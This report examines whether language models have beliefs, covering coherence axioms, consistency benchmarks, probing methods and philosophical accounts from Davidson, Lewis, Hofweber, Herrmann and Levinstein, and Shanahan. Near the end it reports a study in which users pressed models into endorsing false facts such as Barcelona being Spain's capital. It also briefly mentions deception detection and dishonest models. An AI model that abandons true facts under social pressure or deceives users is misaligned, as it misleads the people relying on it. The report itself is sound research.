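If someone says that the post office is open and a minute later says that it is closed, we assume that she is confused or has changed her mind, not that she has no beliefs. A language model may contradict itself in the same way. Whether that is evidence that it never believed either statement depends partly on how the experiment used the axiom.

### Tested, imposed or searched for

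In some cases, researchers measured whether a model satisfied an axiom. In others, they built the axiom into the system or used it to choose a probe.

| Case | Axiom or rule | Readout | Role of the axiom | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viper test, RoBERTa-base | K | True-or-false labels | Tested | Wrong conclusion for 14.4% of accepted premises |
| Ward and colleagues' three questions | K | Yes-or-no answers | Tested | 11% to 27% of conclusions denied |
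| Yoon and colleagues' negated questions | D | Answers to open questions | Tested | Same answer repeated in 37% to 71% of cases |
| Supervised probes, LLaMA 30b | D and the sum rule | Probe outputs | Tested | Same label for both sentences in at least 45% of pairs |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Sum rule | First-token probabilities | Tested | Average violation of 0.293 |
| BeliefBank | D and supplied rules | Stored answers | Imposed by storage and a solver | 97.0% consistency |
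| REFLEX | D and K | Repaired answers | Imposed by a solver | About 96% consistency |
| Llama 2 7B with a logical loss | Negation and implication rules | The model's answers | Imposed by training | 82% and 76% consistency |
| CCS, LLaMA 30b | Sum rule and negation completeness | Probe outputs | Search criterion | Loss of 0.003, accuracy of 56.8% |

None of these cases tests axiom 4 or 5.

A high score is good evidence of belief only if a system without beliefs would be unlikely to get it. If someone fills a spreadsheet column labeled "p" with random numbers between 0 and 1, and a second column labeled "not p" subtracts each number from 1, every row obeys the sum rule. BeliefBank similarly satisfies D whatever Macaw answers, because it stores one label per sentence. Its solver would make even random answers largely consistent.

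CCS has the same weakness for a different reason. It searches many probes for one with a low loss, so finding one mainly shows that the search worked. Farquhar and colleagues proved that a probe with a perfect loss exists for every yes-or-no feature, including whether a question begins with "Is".

The informative results are those the researchers did not enforce. CCS never received labels for individual questions, so its mean accuracy of 71.2% in the original experiment must come from information in the activations. When Calanzone and colleagues trained a model on general classes, its negation consistency on narrower classes rose from 26% to 42%, which is modest evidence that the training changed more than the answers it targeted.

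Coherence can be real even if it comes from training. A child may learn at school that nothing is both a bird and a fish. We say she believes it because she applies the rule to animals the teacher never mentioned, and we should test a trained model the same way.

### The argument from incoherence

The argument from a failed test to the absence of belief goes as follows:

1. Anything that has beliefs has coherent beliefs.
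2. The model is not coherent.
3. Therefore, the model has no beliefs.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. But the premise about believers concerns beliefs, and researchers observe answers, credences and probe outputs. The argument therefore also assumes that these measurements would have reflected the model's beliefs if it had any.

The philosophers Donald Davidson and David Lewis give the best-known support for the premise that believers are coherent. According to Herrmann and Levinstein, both treat coherence as a precondition for attributing any beliefs.

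Davidson asked how an interpreter could come to understand a speaker whose language she does not know. She has to work out both what his sentences mean and what he believes, without knowing either in advance. She can begin only by assuming that he is mostly right about obvious matters, such as whether it is raining. If he agrees to a sentence she has translated as "It is raining" and also to one she has translated as "It is not raining", she has probably mistranslated "not". If no translation made his statements fit together, she would have no grounds for saying that any of them expressed a belief.

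Lewis asked how to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to a physical system. He thought we should attribute to a person the errors we would have made with the same evidence and training. Language models learn from text that contradicts itself, so an interpreter who followed Lewis might expect a model to pick up some of those contradictions.

Davidson's reasoning supports the simpler explanation of the 2020 cloze tests, that the models ignored "not" and did not hold contradictory beliefs about birds. It is harder to apply to the newer models Yoon and colleagues tested. Those models responded to "not" in some questions and ignored it in others, so no single translation of the word makes all their answers coherent.

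Even Davidson's strong view requires a believer's beliefs to be only largely coherent, not perfectly so. His view therefore supports the argument only if the model falls short of that, and a violation rate of 11% does not obviously show that it does.

### Inconsistent people

People violate the axioms. K and its companion rule require them to believe everything that follows from their beliefs, which nobody does. In some cases, it even seems reasonable to hold beliefs that cannot all be true.

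In 1965, David Makinson described one such case, now known as the preface paradox. Suppose a historian has carefully checked each of the 100 claims in her book and believes every one. She also knows that long books nearly always contain mistakes, so she writes in the preface that at least one claim is false. Her 101 beliefs cannot all be true, but it is hard to say which one she should give up.

If she has a credence of 0.99 in each of the book's 100 claims and treats the claims as independent, her credence that they are all true is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 0.37. Her credence that the book contains a mistake is therefore about 0.63. If the threshold for belief is a credence of 0.6, she believes each claim and also believes the preface, so her beliefs are jointly inconsistent even though her credences obey the laws of probability.

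The historian never believes a claim and its negation, so she would pass a test of D that compared sentences in pairs. But she violates K, which would require her to combine her 100 beliefs into the belief that the whole book is correct. A chatbot that answers 100 questions and then says some of its answers are probably wrong is in the same position. If a solver forced it to be consistent, it would have to withdraw the warning or reject an answer it had no particular reason to doubt.

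The paradox does not excuse most of the failures in the table. It depends on many small doubts adding up, whereas Ward and colleagues' items have only two premises. An agent with a credence of 0.99 in each of two premises must have a credence of at least 0.98 in any conclusion that follows from them.

Theories of fragmented belief account for more of these failures. In 1982, Lewis gave an example from his own life. He had believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He had not noticed the inconsistency because he used different beliefs on different occasions. On this theory, a person's beliefs form several fragments, each of which is consistent and guides behaviour in some situations. The axioms can hold within each fragment even when the person's beliefs as a whole violate them.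 Lewis could therefore treat coherence as a precondition of belief and still admit to inconsistent beliefs.

Language models are good candidates for fragmentation because their answers depend so much on the prompt. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that their beliefs are far less stable across contexts than those of people or animals. One reason is that a model readily treats a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role.

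But fragmentation can explain away any contradiction between answers if we assume a separate fragment for every question. The theory is useful only if it predicts which answers come from the same fragment. A researcher could also put the clashing answers into one prompt and ask the model to reconsider them. Lewis gave up his inconsistent beliefs once he noticed the clash. If the model still affirmed both answers, fragmentation would be a poor explanation.

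### A norm for believers or a condition of believing?

The axioms might also describe how believers ought to think, rather than what it takes to be a believer. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes being irrational from being arational. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational because she fails to meet a standard that applies to her, whereas a toaster is arational because no such standard applies to it. On this view, a contradiction cannot show that a model has no beliefs. The model might be an irrational believer or it might be arational, and we need other evidence to decide which.

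Hofweber and colleagues look for that evidence in what a model's internal states are supposed to do. A false belief is defective simply because it is false, but not every state that represents the world is defective when it is false. For example, someone who falsely believes they are the head chef of a French restaurant has made a mistake, but someone who only imagines it has not.

Hofweber and colleagues apply this distinction to models that have only learned to predict text. They conclude that the internal states of such a model are not beliefs, even if they represent the world accurately, because the states only need to help the model predict what comes next. Further training can change this if it rewards truthful answers, because the states then have truth as one of their aims. Connecting the model to its surroundings through a camera could have a similar effect, as could training it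 on text that developers selected for being true.

Beliefs should be coherent because they are supposed to be true. The world contains no contradictions, so anyone with contradictory beliefs has at least one false belief. But internet text does contain contradictions, so if a model's only task is to reproduce the patterns in that text, contradictory outputs may be a sign that it has learned well.

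For credences, Hofweber and colleagues use James Joyce's 1998 argument. It measures inaccuracy with the Brier score, which is the sum of the squared differences between an agent's credences and the truth values, where true is 1 and false is 0. The table compares the credences from the earlier Dutch book example, 0.7 in p and 0.5 in not-p, with credences that sum to 1.

| Credences in p and not-p | Score if p is true | Score if p is false |
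|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.72 |

The coherent credences are closer to the truth in both cases. Joyce showed that for any credences that break the laws of probability, there are coherent ones that are more accurate whatever the facts turn out to be. This gives an agent that aims at accuracy a reason to be coherent that doesn't depend on bets or money, which a language model may not care about.

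Hofweber and colleagues also propose a way to calculate a model's credence in p. A researcher asks "Is it the case that p?" and adds up the probabilities of all the answers that agree, such as "yes" and "indeed". She does the same for the answers that disagree, and then calculates:

credence in p = agreement / (agreement + disagreement)

If the model gives a total probability of 0.54 to agreeing, 0.06 to disagreeing and 0.40 to evasive answers, its credence is 0.54/0.60, or 0.9.

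This formula does not guarantee a credence of 0.1 in not-p, because the researcher has to ask about not-p separately. Hofweber and colleagues deliberately left out the sum rule because they regard it as a standard for good credences, not as part of what makes something a credence. On this account, Qwen's average violation of 0.293 counts against its rationality but doesn't show that it lacks credences. The formula can't show that a model has credences either, since it would also produce a number for a network with random parameters. Hofweber and colleagues assume that the model has beliefs before they use the formula to measure how strong those beliefs are.

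Their account of belief has two difficulties. The first, which they acknowledge, is that human raters reward answers they think are true, so a model might learn to aim at what raters believe. The second is that the account makes belief depend on the developers' purposes. Two networks could have identical parameters and have learned from the same text, which one network's developers chose because it was true and the other's chose for another reason. Only the first network would be a candidate for having beliefs, although both would give the same results on every test in this report. Someone who wants beliefs to explain a model's behaviour would have little use for this distinction.

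Failed tests are also hard to interpret on this account because most chatbots first learned to predict contradictory text and then received rewards for truthful answers. When such a model contradicts itself, it may be violating the norm of coherence or accurately reproducing its training text. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to train a model from scratch on text whose coherence they control.

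In a 2024 companion study, Peter Hase, Hofweber and others found that a model's probabilities tracked the degree of incoherence in its training text. Hofweber and colleagues take this as support for the view that rational norms influence models. But we would expect the same result from a model that had only learned how often each statement appeared. Betz and Richardson found this pattern when they trained models on the texts of simulated authors.

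### The uncle who is always wrong

A readout could also make a model's coherent beliefs look incoherent. For example, Qwen's first-token probabilities and its stated probabilities erred in opposite directions, so at least one of them must misrepresent the model's credences, if it has any.

Levinstein and Herrmann use an analogy to illustrate a further complication with probes. Suppose a man earns money by forecasting stock prices, and his only source is his uncle, who is always wrong about whether a price will rise or fall. The man reverses every prediction and makes excellent forecasts. His forecasts depend entirely on what his uncle tells him, but they are not his uncle's beliefs, since the uncle still buys the stocks he expects to rise.

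A probe is trained to match the correct labels, so it uses whatever information in the activations helps it do so. Its outputs can be accurate even if the model never uses that information, or uses it in a different way. An accurate probe therefore doesn't show that the model has accurate beliefs.

Suppose the uncle makes two consistent predictions, that a price will rise and that it will not fall. If the nephew reverses only the prediction without a negation, he will forecast that the price will fall and that it will not. The contradiction comes from his method, not from his uncle. Similarly, when the probes on LLaMA 30b gave the same label to a sentence and its negation, the fault may have been in the direction the probes had learned. Bürger and colleagues showed how this can happen when the training sentences contain no negations.

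Levinstein and Herrmann draw on three conditions that Jacqueline Harding proposed in 2023 for when a pattern of activations represents a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the model must use it to do its task, and it must be possible for the pattern to be wrong. The nephew's forecasts carry information about stock prices, but his uncle does not use them. To test whether a model uses what a probe detects, researchers have to change the activations and see how the model's behaviour changes, as Marks and Tegmark did when they made a model label false statements as true.

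### Four criteria for a belief-like representation

Herrmann and Levinstein give four criteria for deciding whether a representation inside a model is belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy requires the representation to be mostly right about matters on which we expect the model to have true beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein want beliefs to help explain why language models perform so well, and false beliefs would rarely do that. They considered requiring only that beliefs be reasonable given the training text, but that is much harder to check when the text includes most of the internet. Researchers can measure accuracy only on settled questions, so they cannot use "Humans have free will" to test whether a probe reads a model's beliefs correctly.

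Coherence requires beliefs that are logically consistent or nearly so, or credences that roughly follow the laws of probability. The representation must also cover combinations of sentences and be stable under rewording. If a model represents "The cup is to the right of the dog" as true, it should also represent "The dog is to the left of the cup" as true. Otherwise, we cannot say which view of the scene the model takes.

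Uniformity requires that the same method of reading the representation work across subjects. We can't rely on a probe that works for cities but not for numbers to find out what a model believes about a new subject. Herrmann and Levinstein describe this as a practical requirement. They accept that a model that tracked truth in a different way for each subject would have beliefs in some sense, but not a single belief-like representation.

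Use requires the representation to guide the model's output as a belief would. Suppose a model recommends taking an umbrella in the rain, and researchers shift its activation for "Umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. If it now recommends a newspaper instead, it was probably using that representation. But in general we don't know how a model combines its beliefs with everything else that affects its answers. The same true belief can lead to opposite outputs, because it would help an honest model inform people and a dishonest one deceive them.

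Herrmann and Levinstein consider coherence too weak on its own because, as with CCS, a probe could satisfy it by tracking common opinion or what is true in a possible world other than ours. Their other criteria help exclude such probes. A probe that tracked another possible world would fail the accuracy criterion if that world differed enough from ours. One that tracked common opinion might be accurate, but it would fail the use criterion if changing what it detected did not change the model's answers as a change of belief should.

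Failing the coherence criterion shows less than the argument from incoherence implies. Herrmann and Levinstein conclude that describing a model as having beliefs would not be very useful if none of its representations met their criteria. But they also point out that many theories of belief don't require an internal representation. On those theories, a model could fail every probe test and still have beliefs because of how it behaves.

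### How much incoherence is too much?

None of these researchers gives a threshold for how consistent a model must be to count as having beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein argue that people are coherent "enough" for theories of belief to be useful, and that the same standard should apply to models. Hase and colleagues require only some degree of consistency.

Smolin and Wilder ask about prediction instead of coherence. They start from a definition by Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, which requires only that attributing beliefs and desires to a rational system predicts its actions "sufficiently well". This also leaves the threshold unspecified.

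Smolin and Wilder's conclusions depend on the standard for having beliefs. They report that early language models are not necessarily worth describing as having beliefs, because one hidden number predicted their answers poorly. But they suggest that even the less capable models in their study can usefully be described as having degrees of belief, since those models' choices rose and fell with that number. A weaker model might have a degree of belief that it cannot reliably turn into a probability or a bet. They add that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs.

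A single percentage would be a poor threshold, because the pattern of contradictions matters as well as the rate. Suppose two models each contradict themselves on 10% of questions, one only on questions about dinosaurs and the other at random. We could still rely on the first model's answers about everything else and explain its behaviour by attributing beliefs to it, but we would never know which of the second model's answers to trust.

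Comparing the model with people would be more informative. If people answered the same questions in the same format and contradicted themselves just as often, the rate could not show that the model lacks beliefs, unless the people lacked them too. A higher rate for the model would not settle whether it has beliefs, but it would show that the questions alone did not cause its contradictions.

Instability can also be evidence about what kind of beliefs a model has. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tested whether models have beliefs that they protect because much else depends on them. For example, people normally keep believing that 2 + 2 = 4 even if they cannot answer a clever argument against it, because all counting and measuring relies on it.

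Sokol and colleagues pressed 16 models to give up five well-established facts, without offering evidence against them. Eight of the models were from October 2025, and the other eight were their successors from February 2026. In one conversation, the user got the model to agree that they were friends and that friends should trust each other, then insisted that Barcelona was the capital of Spain. Some models accepted this. In others, the user got the model to admit that it could not be certain of anything, then applied this to arithmetic. The researchers counted a model as giving in if it endorsed the false statement or suspended judgment on the true one.

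They found conversations in which models gave up the facts, although some newer models took longer to do so. They take this as evidence that these facts are not core beliefs for the models under the tested conditions. They do not conclude that the models have no beliefs, and their argument does not depend on whether the models have any.

This restraint is justified, because the study did not show that the models give up these facts as easily as trivial ones. Some models may also have treated the friendly conversation as a game and played along. A model that switches its answer from Madrid to Barcelona violates axiom D only if it still believes that Barcelona is not the capital.

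### Does a bare model make judgments?

Some doubts about belief in language models have little to do with coherence. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, distinguishes the bare model, which only assigns probabilities to possible next tokens, from the larger system that uses it to hold a conversation. He argues that a bare model is "not in the business of making judgements". It may give "Burundi" a high probability after "The country to the south of Rwanda is", but knowing which word is likely to come next is different from knowing where Burundi is. A model also gives "little" a high probability after "Twinkle, twinkle", where there is no fact about the world to know.

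Shanahan argues that a system has beliefs about the world, in the full sense, only if it can update them in response to evidence from the world. A person unsure about Burundi can look at a map or ask someone, but a bare model cannot compare its words with anything outside them. Shanahan also claims that the model's internal mechanisms cannot be sensitive to whether the word sequences it predicts are true.

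Levinstein and Herrmann reply that this last claim confuses a system's goal with its means of reaching that goal. An investor who cares only about profit still has beliefs about companies, because accurate beliefs help her make money. Similarly, a model whose only goal is to predict text might track what is true because this improves its predictions. Herrmann and Levinstein add that evolution selected our ancestors for reproductive success, and people still came to track the truth about many things.

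The reply shows that a bare model could have beliefs, but not that any model does. Levinstein and Herrmann accept that some environments create little pressure to form accurate beliefs, or any beliefs at all, so they treat whether language models have beliefs as a largely empirical question. They also leave open whether the hidden variables that a model uses to predict text amount to a model of the world.

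The reply does not fully answer Hofweber and colleagues, who accept that a model might represent the world accurately in order to predict text. They deny that such representations are beliefs, because their purpose is prediction rather than truth. But evolution also selected for something other than truth, so if their argument holds, it is unclear why human brain states should count as beliefs.

Shanahan (2024) explains in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* that he was asking when it is appropriate to use the word "belief", not making a claim about what language models ultimately are. The word was originally used for people and animals that act and find things out. In his example, a person asked whether a pot is full of water can look inside and report back, but a simple chatbot cannot. The word becomes more appropriate as systems become able to process images, retrieve web pages,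 run programs or control a robot. By this standard, a current chatbot that searches the web and corrects its answer is a better candidate for belief than the chatbots of 2022 were.

Satisfying the axioms would do little to remove Shanahan's doubt. He points out that a valid inference does not depend on its subject matter. If every squirgle is splonky, a squirgle named Gilfred must be splonky too, even though the words mean nothing. A system could therefore satisfy K without being able to check any facts. To address his doubt, a researcher would have to let the system look into the pot, then test whether its answer and the other answers that depend on it changed with the water level.
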